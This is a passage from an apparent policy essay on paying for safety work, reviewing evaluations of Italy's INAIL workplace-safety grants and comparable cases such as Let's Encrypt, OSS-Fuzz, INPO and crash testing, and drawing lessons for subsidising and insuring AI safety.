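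To apply, a firm fills in an online form, and the system calculates a score based on factors such as the firm's size, its industry and the type of project. Firms that score above a threshold can take part in the "click day", when they submit their requests online and INAIL accepts them in order of arrival until each region's budget runs out. Dettmann and colleagues say the budgets run out in a few minutes, or even seconds. Successful firms then send in their documents. INAIL checks the project, the firm makes the investment, and INAIL checks again before paying. The process can take 18 to 24 months.

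### Why the click day resembles a lottery

In the 2013 call, 4,211 firms got through the click day and 18,770 did not. If hundredths of a second separated the two groups, luck probably decided most cases, and the firms that missed out show how the others would have fared without a grant. This is much better than comparing applicants with firms that never applied.

Marrocco, Castaldo and Forti, in *Evaluation of the effect of OSH ISI-Inail’s policy on firms’ survival*, tested whether firms' characteristics predicted success on the click day. Firms' financial accounts predicted very little. Firms in central Italy had a better chance because fewer firms there were competing for a fixed regional budget. The winners also had slightly higher revenues and more employees on average, so selection was not perfectly random. Ragazzi and Colagiacomo (2020) mention that many firms rely on professional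 advisers, and a practised adviser may well click faster than a firm's owner.

Dropouts are a bigger problem. *The problem of attrition in impact evaluation* (Ragazzi, Falavigna and colleagues, 2023) reports that an average of 40% of the selected firms never received the money. The share was 51% in 2011 and 29% in 2015. Some firms gave up, and INAIL rejected others because of problems with their paperwork, project or finished investment.

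The firms that dropped out were financially weaker. About 12% of them later closed or failed, compared with 5% of the firms that INAIL paid. If researchers compare only the paid firms with all the firms that lost on the click day, they remove weaker firms from one group but not the other. The grant will then look more effective than it was, at least if struggling firms also have more accidents.

Because INAIL pays at the end, a firm has to finance the whole investment first, and smaller firms were more likely to drop out. INAIL has considered using its eligibility rules to exclude firms that are likely to leave. But Ragazzi and colleagues' best prediction model wrongly flagged as likely dropouts about 29% of the firms that completed their investments. Excluding firms on that basis would turn away many of those the programme was meant to help. Paying part of the grant earlier might work better.

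### Injuries after firms bought new machines

The most encouraging result comes from the 2013 call. In a chapter of *È possibile incentivare la sicurezza sui luoghi di lavoro?* (Castaldo, Ragazzi and Sella, 2023), Gabriele D'Amore, Angelo Castaldo and Alessia Marrocco studied companies that applied for money to buy new machines or upgrade old ones. They started with 14,299 firms, matched those that received grants with similar firms that failed to get one on the click day, and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. INAIL funded this research and also the studies below that found little or no effect.

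Between 2011–2013 and 2015–2019, the annual injury rate fell by 240 more injuries per 100,000 employees at the funded firms than at the matched firms. The standard error is 90, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 60 to 420. The estimated injury rate for the model's reference group of firms is about 1,650 per 100,000, so the additional fall is roughly 15% of that rate.

That is a substantial fall, but at a company with 20 employees it would prevent only one injury about every 21 years. The 2013 call had a budget of about €307 million, or €73,000 for each firm selected. If a new machine lasted ten years, a grant of that size to a 20-person company would cost about €150,000 per injury prevented, with a range of about €90,000 to nearly €600,000 based on the confidence interval. These figures leave out any gain in production and any reduction in occupational diseases, which can take decades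 to appear.

D'Amore and his co-authors checked whether the two groups were already diverging before the grants. Between 2011 and 2012 the difference was only 20 injuries per 100,000, but the standard error was 100, so the test could have missed an earlier difference almost as large as the effect they report.

They also found a larger reduction, of about 280 injuries per 100,000, when they left out 2015 and counted only years in which all the new machines were running. They suggest that the benefit grows with time. But when they adjusted differently for firms' finances, the estimated reduction fell from 340 with 2015 included to 230 without it. Both methods show a reduction in injuries, but only the first supports the claim that it grows.

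The estimate also reflects large firms more than small ones. Injuries at a tiny firm vary a lot from year to year, so the analysis weights each firm by the square of its number of employees. A firm with 100 employees counts roughly a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. This sensibly reduces noise, but the programme is mainly for small firms, which may have benefited more or less than this weighted average.

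### Looking for the right kind of injury

Ragazzi, Sella and Radin matched each type of investment with the type of injury it was supposed to reduce. A hoist, for example, should prevent strained backs but not burns, so counting every injury at a firm that bought one could hide its effect. They concentrated on strain injuries, for which INAIL's records gave a good match and a large sample of 2,718 funded applications and 22,749 that lost on the click day between 2011 and 2018.

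The researchers expected clearer results than before and called what they found "rather discomforting". Their simplest comparison showed nothing of note. They then tried many combinations of funding call, time since the grant, measure of accidents and sample of firms. With one statistical method, they found 25 significant reductions in all injuries and 19 in strain injuries; with another, they found 11 and 12. These were a small share of the models they ran, and they followed no pattern. For example, an effect might appear four years after one call but not after the next.

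Even if the grants had no effect, 200 independent tests at the 10% significance level would produce about ten apparent reductions in injuries by chance. The Italian tests were not independent, because many of the same firms appeared in more than one, so a few years in which those firms happened to have few injuries could produce several significant results together.

This does not show that the grants failed. Strain injuries are rare at any one firm, and some of the firms that lost on the click day probably bought the equipment anyway, which would make the grants look less effective. The boundary between a sudden strain and a disease that develops slowly is also unclear. D'Amore and his co-authors averaged several years, which reduces the effect of chance and may explain why they found a reduction when a search through single years found none. Still, a large benefit should have appeared more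 consistently among the injuries the equipment was meant to prevent.

### Paying for management systems

ISI also pays consultants and certifiers to help firms adopt a risk-management system, a set of procedures for identifying hazards, training staff and responding to emergencies. This is the part of the programme most like an AI firm writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor. Dettmann and colleagues expected such a system to have little or no direct effect on accidents, but thought it might make other safety investments work better.

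An early study, in the same book as the research on new machines, covered 1,293 funded local units and 6,976 unfunded ones from the calls of 2011 to 2015. A unit is roughly a group of workers at one site whose jobs carry similar risks. In the third year after the click day, funded units had 0.12 fewer severe accidents each than the comparison group, a large difference given that the average in a similar sample was about 0.3. But this result covered only units that existed throughout the period. When the researchers included units that opened or closed, almost none of their results remained significant. They later described the early findings as "very volatile and not reliable".

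Dettmann, Ragazzi and Sella (2025), in *Evaluating incentives for investments to enhance occupational safety and health*, tried again with 7,801 units from the calls of 2012 to 2016. Of these, 1,202 received grants, 1,131 dropped out and 5,468 were not selected on the click day. To deal with the dropouts, their new method in effect compares all the selected units with all the unselected ones, then adjusts for the share of selected units that received a grant. The table converts their preliminary estimates into percentages.

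| Effect of a grant on | Main estimate | After adding data on firms' finances |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents per employee | Down 27% | Down 21%, weaker evidence |
| Number of severe accidents | Up 11%, not significant | Up 14%, not significant |
| Other accidents per employee | Down 59% | Down 47%, not significant |
| Number of other accidents | Up 3%, not significant | Up 13%, not significant |

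Dettmann and colleagues report significance levels but no standard errors. If those levels have their usual meaning, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50%, around the estimate of 27%. The estimates also weakened when the model controlled for firms' finances, though that check used a smaller and somewhat different sample.

Accidents per employee fell, but the number of accidents did not. One possible explanation is that funded firms hired more people, so each worker was safer but just as many got hurt. The model partly adjusts for size, so this may not be the whole explanation. The reduction may also have happened mostly in very small units. One accident at a five-person workshop is 200 per 1,000 employees, while one at a 100-person factory is 10, so a few lucky years at small workshops could lower the average rate without changing the total much.

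Some firms may also have wanted the certificate more than a safer workplace, because a certified system can help a company win public contracts. Dettmann and colleagues planned to check how many applicants were only getting or renewing a certificate for that purpose. An AI developer that needs an audit report to win large customers could use a grant in the same way.

All these studies depend on firms reporting their accidents. *Silent alarms* (Angei, 2025) examines how often Italian employers fail to do so. A new management system could improve reporting, which would make a firm look more dangerous even as it became safer. It could also give managers a reason not to report accidents. Severe accidents are harder to hide, so counts of them are probably more reliable, but there are fewer of them.

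### Grants that keep firms in business

The same 2013 call had a clearer effect on whether firms survived. Marrocco and colleagues followed 8,639 companies. Between 2015 and 2019, 5% of the 1,069 firms that received a grant went bankrupt, closed or entered liquidation, compared with 10% of both the 1,010 that dropped out and the roughly 6,560 that lost on the click day.

In the fairest comparison, which counts the dropouts as winners, winning on the click day reduced the chance of failure by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). When Marrocco and colleagues left out the dropouts and matched funded firms with similar unfunded ones, they estimated larger reductions of 4.5 points (2.5 to 6.4) by one method and 3.7 points (1.5 to 5.8) by another.

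They consider 1.5 points an underestimate of the grants' effect, because about half of the selected firms never received any money. They are right, but a simple correction gives a smaller number than theirs. If being selected made no difference to firms that dropped out, the whole effect came from the 51% that received grants, and the effect on those firms was about 2.9 points. The matched estimates may be higher because a firm that goes bankrupt before finishing its project counts as a dropout, which makes the funded group look financially healthier than it was.

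The sample may also exaggerate the effect because Marrocco and colleagues excluded firms that won grants in later years, to avoid counting any firm as funded twice. Only surviving firms could win later, and the losers of 2013 had more reason to keep applying, so this exclusion probably removed more survivors from the unfunded group than from the funded group. Marrocco and colleagues advise reading their results as evidence that the programme helped, without relying on the exact size of the effect. The journal version, *Do Occupational Safety and Health Direct Investment Policies Affect Firm Survival?* (2025), also reports a significant improvement in survival.

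Keeping firms alive might be a good use of industrial policy, but it is not the same as preventing injuries. A business with a better machine and €130,000 of public money should be more likely to survive, whether or not anyone is safer. For AI, keeping firms alive could even be harmful if the grant saved a struggling frontier developer, because an extra competitor makes a catastrophe more likely in some of the race models.

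### Ohio's grants and tractor frames

Some estimates from American programmes are much larger. Ohio's public workers' compensation insurer gives employers matching grants for safety equipment. Steven Wurzelbacher and colleagues studied 468 of these employers in 2014 and found that injury claims fell by 66% among employees whose jobs the new equipment affected, while the cost of claims per affected employee fell by 81%.

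These figures come from comparing the same workers' jobs before and after the grant. The researchers adjusted for general trends, but that does not remove the effect of when firms apply. If a firm that averages one injury a year applies after a year with three, it will probably have about one the next year, a fall of two-thirds, even if it never uses the new equipment. Looking at several years before the grant reduces this problem but does not eliminate it if bad years prompt firms to apply, or if employers request money for the jobs where people have just been hurt.

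The Italian data suggest that this is a real concern. In the sample used by Dettmann and colleagues, 34% of funded units had already had a severe accident, compared with 30% of those that lost on the click day. But the losers had also applied, so their injuries should fall back towards normal in much the same way, and comparing the two groups removes most of the error. Ohio's equipment may well have prevented a great many injuries, and a lottery among its applicants would have shown how many.

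Rebates for tractor safety frames are a simpler case. When a tractor overturns, a steel frame or cab can keep it from crushing the driver, especially if the driver is wearing a seat belt. Many old tractors have no frame, and in 2006 New York began paying farmers part of the cost of adding one. Julie Sorensen and colleagues compared regions of New York and Pennsylvania in a trial with 391 farm owners. Some regions got rebates, some got advertising and safety messages, one got both, and one got neither. Farmers who were offered both became the most willing to add a frame.

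The trial measured farmers' intentions and whether they fitted frames, and it was far too small to measure an effect on deaths. This matters less than it would for a management system, because engineers already know what a frame does when a tractor rolls over. A government that pays for frames can therefore estimate how many lives they will save without waiting for accidents, which it can't do for risk-management manuals.

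### Inspection and free advice

A government could also inspect workplaces. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a study of California's random safety inspections, comparing 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment. This reduction in injuries is smaller than the roughly 15% from Italy's new machines, but an inspection costs the government far less than €73,000, and firms have to pay for any improvements themselves.

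The evidence for free safety advice is weaker. In a 2003 study, James Baggs, Barbara Silverstein and Michael Foley compared workplaces in Washington State that had received an enforcement inspection, a voluntary consultation, both or neither. Inspections were associated with a larger fall in injury claims at fixed workplaces, but consultations were not. The data included few consultations, and employers chose whether to request one, so the study could easily have missed a benefit.

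Dyreborg and colleagues found a similar ranking in their review, which covers studies published up to 2015 and so includes none of the ISI evaluations described here. Engineering changes, such as guards on machines, reduced injuries most, especially when they worked without anyone choosing to use them. Enforcement had smaller but more consistent effects. The evidence on audits and certification was too limited to support a conclusion. The review's results on economic incentives disagreed with those of earlier reviews.

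Inspections and grants can also work together. An inspector can find a dangerous machine that the owner would rather ignore, and a grant can help the owner replace it. Their order matters if the government wants to avoid paying for legal minimums, because INAIL would refuse to fund anything the inspector can require.

### What carries over to AI

The workplace evidence applies best to small downstream firms with ordinary problems. A ten-person software company, like an Italian workshop, may be unable to pay up front for safety improvements. Evaluators can count how often its chatbot leaks customers' addresses or gives them wrong information about refunds before and after a grant. A government could keep the click day's main advantage, near-random selection, by running an actual lottery among eligible applicants, which would be fairer to firms with slow internet connections. It should decide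 in advance which mistakes to count and then follow every winner, including those that drop out.

A similar study of AI safety subsidies would first need records of harm. INAIL knows about injuries because it insures workers and pays their claims, but no similar body collects claims from people harmed by AI, and many victims may not know that an AI system was involved. A programme that awarded grants by lottery could require both winners and losers to log incidents, though the losers might be reluctant to do so.

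The remedies are less certain too. A guard on a saw works in much the same way every day, but people who want to misuse a language model look for ways round its safeguards, so a defence that works in March may fail in June. Like test suites, safeguards need money for updates. Measures that work without a "decision to use" probably have an advantage in AI safety as well, because a safeguard that a developer builds into a model and switches on by default will reach more users than a free toolkit that each downstream firm has to find, install and understand.

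Catastrophes are too rare for us to tell whether a subsidy prevents them by counting accidents. Suppose five frontier developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. A subsidy that halved that chance would prevent one disaster every 40 years on average. That would be extremely valuable, but nobody could detect it in the data. The Italian researchers had thousands of firms and an outcome that happens every day, and they still struggled to tell whether some of the grants worked.

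Funders of work on severe risks will have to measure something that can be observed before an accident, such as how often expert attackers defeat a safeguard, or how many dangerous flaws a developer finds and fixes. Those measures are useful only to the extent that they predict accidents. Decades of overturned tractors have settled that question for tractor frames, but a subsidised AI firm could pass every test and still have a dangerous flaw that nobody had thought to test for.

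## Pooled safety work in other industries

Italy paid each firm separately for its own equipment. But some safety work only needs to be done once for a whole industry, and firms in several industries have shared the cost, often with little or no public money. The best-documented case is web encryption, which many small websites lacked until a non-profit offered it free.

### What a website used to need

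HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, stops anyone between a visitor and a website from reading or altering the data they exchange. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a digital file in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers accept certificates only from authorities that the browser makers trust.

In 2015 the five largest commercial certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one web address, according to *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who include the service's founders. A bank wouldn't notice this fixed cost, but a small volunteer group might refuse to pay it.

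The labour of setting up a website's certificate could cost more than the certificate itself. Someone had to create a key, send a request, prove control of the address, wait, sometimes for days, and then change the server's settings. Installation alone often took over an hour, and the owner had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study found that site owners had set up only 45% of certificates correctly and let about a fifth expire.

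A low price did not solve this. From 2011, StartCom gave free certificates to non-commercial sites but charged to cancel them. The fee caused trouble in 2014, when the Heartbleed flaw forced many sites to replace their certificates quickly.

Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, made website certificates free and removed most of the labour of getting them. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, receives a random code, and posts it at a set address on the site. Let's Encrypt checks that the code is there and issues the certificate. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewals. Automation makes each additional certificate cheap enough for Let's Encrypt to give away. Because the certificates are free, a hosting company can also order them for all its customers at once.

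### Who paid for the free certificates

People at Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, started Let's Encrypt and formed a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run it. Mozilla, the EFF, and the network companies Akamai and Cisco promised the first money in 2014. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, when 83% of its income came from corporate sponsors. The founders' paper also acknowledges American government research grants, so public money helped a little.

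Let's Encrypt's 2019 budget was $3.3 million, excluding services that companies donated, or about two cents for each of the 155 million web addresses it then covered. A few companies that depend on a trustworthy web gained enough to cover such a small budget themselves, even though everyone else could benefit without paying.

ISRG also needed browsers to trust it. Older phones could take years to recognise a new authority, and buying an established authority's credentials would have cost an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, an existing authority, agreed to vouch for ISRG's certificates, so nearly all browsers accepted them immediately. Aas and colleagues argue that rival schemes for free authentication failed because they needed browsers and websites to change at the same time.

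### How much of the rise came from Let's Encrypt

The share of page loads using HTTPS has risen greatly, though sources give different baselines. In Google's Chrome browser, it rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 72–95% by 2019. In Firefox, the worldwide share rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years, according to ISRG's *10 years*. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, puts the starting point at 39%.

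Let's Encrypt has a much bigger role when measured by websites instead of page loads, though this measure counts a rarely visited blog as much as a search engine. APNIC's *Ten years of Let’s Encrypt* (2026) reports that fewer than 40% of sites had encryption when the service was becoming popular and at least 88% have it now. Over 60% of the encrypted sites use Let's Encrypt.

Popular sites mostly adopted encryption without Let's Encrypt. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016), an outside study of its first year, found that 98% of the domains using Let's Encrypt were outside the million most popular. More than half of page loads already used encryption by then, while Let's Encrypt covered about 2% of the domains in the study. In September 2019, its certificates still secured only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in the test version of Firefox.

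Aas and colleagues also followed 141,000 sites that stayed among the most popular million from 2015 to 2019. The share without encryption fell from 44% to 14%, a drop of about 42,000 sites. By 2019, about 30,000 of the 141,000 sites used Let's Encrypt. But in a separate count of popular sites that adopted Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously used another certificate authority. If the same share applies to these 30,000 sites, Let's Encrypt brought encryption to roughly 7,600 of them, or 18% of the drop.

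Other pressures explain much of the rest, and Aas, who runs ISRG, writes that "We can't claim all the credit". Leaks about American government surveillance in 2013 prompted many companies to encrypt their traffic, and browsers later began warning visitors about sites that didn't. Let's Encrypt may deserve some credit for those warnings too, because browser makers would have found them harder to introduce if small sites had to pay $178 a year for a certificate. Nobody has measured this indirect effect.

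The evidence is stronger for small websites. Most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt were new to encryption, and the large commercial certificate authorities charged at least as much in 2019 as in 2015, so cheaper competitors can't explain the growth in encryption. In the first year, more than 90% of Let's Encrypt's domains at hosting companies were on shared servers, the cheapest kind of hosting. Sharing the cost raised the use of encryption among the sites least likely to pay for it.

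Many of those owners never made a decision, since three hosting companies, Shopify, OVH and WordPress.com's owner Automattic, accounted for 47% of the domains that Aertsen and colleagues counted. Free certificates elsewhere often went unused. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of domains used the certificates they had obtained. Aertsen and colleagues scanned 25,000 addresses and found the certificates working on 63%. That figure is a minimum, because some of the other certificates may have protected email or private networks.

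The number of certificates is a poor measure of safety. According to ISRG (2025), the number of websites it served rose from 492 million to 762 million in a year, yet the worldwide share of encrypted connections has stayed at around 80% for years. Encryption also protects connections to phishing sites. By some measures, more than half of these sites now use HTTPS, many with free certificates. None of these studies counts the thefts that encryption prevented.

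Sharing also creates a common point of failure. In 2020 Let's Encrypt announced that it would cancel about three million certificates within days because of a fault in its software.

### OSS-Fuzz

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, also helped prompt a second free service, OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in December 2016 to test important open-source software. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, but only a handful of people maintained it. Because it is open-source, its users had a strong incentive to let someone else pay for testing.

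Fuzzing feeds a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. The software's maintainers write a short piece of code that passes the inputs to the part they want to test. Google's computers then run the tests continuously, report faults privately and check whether each repair works. Google normally publishes a fault after 90 days even if nobody has fixed it. It pays for the computers because its own products use much of the software.

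By Google's count, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 security vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025. This is better evidence than a count of users, because a repair changes the product. In a 2021 study of 23,907 bugs in 316 projects, Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz often caught bugs quickly and that developers often fixed them quickly. There was no comparison group, and maintainers might have found some of the bugs anyway. Attackers could never have exploited some others. However, few volunteers could have afforded that much computing power.

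The service doesn't pay for most of the repairs. If each of the 50,000 bugs took two hours to fix, the work would take one full-time programmer about 50 years. A free evaluation of an AI model likewise doesn't pay for fixing the problems it finds.

OSS-Fuzz also tests only the code that someone has written a test to reach. In 2024 Google used a language model to write extra tests and found 26 more vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. The same year, a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program that OSS-Fuzz had been testing. A trusted maintainer had added it on purpose, and fuzzing is designed mainly to find accidental bugs.

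### Crash tests, reactors and oil wells

Google could pay for OSS-Fuzz by itself. Other industries needed several companies to contribute, and in two of the three cases below, government rules helped bring them in.

| Body | Who pays | Why companies take part | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | American car insurers | They choose to, since safer cars mean fewer claims | Crash tests, research and published ratings |
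| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Owners of American nuclear plants | Their insurer requires membership | Inspections, research, good practice and staff |
| Marine Well Containment Company | Oil companies | Regulators require access to such equipment | Equipment and crews for sealing a blown-out well |

Insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It buys cars from dealers and crashes them, so a manufacturer can't refuse a test or choose a gentler tester. It found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". The figure for its side test was 70%. The institute ran these studies itself, and careful drivers may choose safer cars, which could inflate the figures, though a driver's care should matter less once a crash has begun.

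Manufacturers redesigned cars that did badly, but some improved only what the institute measured. In 2016 the institute repeated its driver-side test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on that side. The institute then added a passenger-side test. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a shared evaluation without making it safer in other respects, and this would be harder to notice than structural damage to a car.

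INPO began in 1979, after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to Trout, plant owners realised that one company's accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them. INPO inspects and grades plants, mostly in confidence, and relies on owners' embarrassment in front of their peers. It once forced out a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the nuclear regulator.

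INPO also has financial leverage. The regulator requires plants to carry property insurance, which owners buy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers. The insurer covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. A 1975 law had already made owners share the cost of each other's worst accidents, but they would pay only after an accident. Trout points out that owners created no effective safety body until they had suffered an accident and begun paying premiums in advance.

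Trout calls the result an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself. Emergency shutdowns, a rough sign of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the government also tightened its rules after the same accident, and every American plant belonged to INPO, so INPO's effect can't be separated from the government's. Membership didn't prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

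Most American nuclear companies in 1979 were also regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew with each other, whereas AI developers would be sharing with direct competitors.

The oil industry began sharing equipment for sealing deepwater wells after a 2010 blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and leaked oil for 87 days. No company had equipment ready that could quickly seal a well a mile under water, so ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to build some. Regulators began requiring deepwater drillers to show they could get such equipment, and smaller companies could pay to use it or join a rival group. This is close to an ideal case for sharing, because the equipment is expensive and nearly always idle.

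In a 2012 drill, crews lowered a cap to the seabed almost 7,000 feet down. The equipment has not had to stop a real blowout on the scale of BP's. It could shorten a spill, but it would not have saved the 11 workers killed in BP's. A presidential commission recommended a separate safety body modelled on INPO and independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but the industry set one up inside the institute in 2011.

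How a fund is financed can matter as much as its size. The United States also has a fund for oil spill damage, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout expects this kind of fund to make companies less careful than any private insurance would, because a careless company pays the same tax as a careful one. A levy on AI companies to fund shared safety research would have the same weakness unless the rate depended on how safely each company behaved.

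### An insurer that funds research

Trout wants to give frontier AI developers an insurer like the nuclear owners' mutual. A law would require the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and none could insure itself through its own subsidiary. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide it, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual and, if they couldn't agree, force insurance companies to cover them jointly.

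Either arrangement would probably leave a single insurer for all the developers, which is how the proposal deals with spillovers. If that insurer paid for a better way to control AI agents, it would keep much of the benefit, because every developer that adopted the method would be less likely to make a claim. The developers could also lend the insurer engineers, as nuclear companies do.

The sums could be large by the standards of safety research. Trout suggests that ordinary insurers might charge annual premiums of more than 10% of the cover. At 10%, five developers with $2 billion of cover each would pay a total of $1 billion a year, and an insurer that put 5% of that into research would spend $50 million. A mutual should charge much less, saving the developers money but leaving less for research.

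The insurer would still undervalue the worst disasters, because it can lose no more than the policy limit. Suppose a research project cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The project saves society an average of $100 million a year, but it saves an insurer with $2 billion at stake only $2 million. Trout accepts a different limitation, that insurers won't pay for speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to their customers' current products. The proposal would mainly help research on dangerous-capability tests, on controlling untrustworthy agents and perhaps on understanding how models work internally. Trout says public grants "remain essential" for more exploratory research.

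Liability rules would also affect how the insurer spent its money. If courts blame a developer only for falling below the industry's usual standard, a single insurer has little reason to fund research that would raise that standard, and might prefer to spend on lawyers. Trout therefore favours making developers pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI. According to the article, the company did not finance the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. A law that made AI insurance compulsory could still help the whole business. But the article includes evidence against its own case, such as cyber insurers whose lawyers helped clients hide damaging information, and it criticises a broad mandate that would create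 many more customers than the narrow one it recommends.

### The AI industry's own fund

AI companies have already pooled some money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety together, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In October 2023 the forum and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million for outside researchers.

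OpenAI alone spent that much on research and development in less than a day, on average, in 2024. The fund would have paid for two and a half of the $4 million laboratories in the earlier examples, or for Let's Encrypt for three years at its 2019 budget. A small fund can therefore do a great deal if it pays for something that everyone can copy at almost no cost, but not much for work that needs a laboratory, hundreds of participants or thousands of processors. The grants also go to outsiders, so they don't directly lower any developer's costs.

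The forum is voluntary and doesn't inspect or grade its members as INPO does. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, which costs little and could prevent several companies from making the same mistake. Trout thinks the forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

### When cooperation breaks the law

Competitors who meet to discuss safety can also agree to do less of it. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The companies had promised to share their patents, so none could gain an advantage by being first. They settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler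 escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

These cases fit the theory that pooling research can weaken the incentive to beat a rival. They also give careful companies a reason to avoid legitimate cooperation. American law has reduced the penalties for registered joint research since 1984, but a company may still worry about who takes part and what else they discuss. In December 2024 American regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from an American security think tank, recommends that the government specify when AI companies may coordinate and share information on safety.

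The legal risk depends on what the companies share. A common laboratory or library of tests should be fairly easy to defend, especially if outsiders can use it and each developer still decides what to release. Without a law or clear guidance allowing it, an agreement to delay new models for two months of testing would be much riskier, because customers would lose two months of competition. But if every developer fears losing customers to the others, that agreement might improve safety more than the laboratory would. Trout suggests that a compulsory mutual could protect developers from antitrust claims over safety practices.
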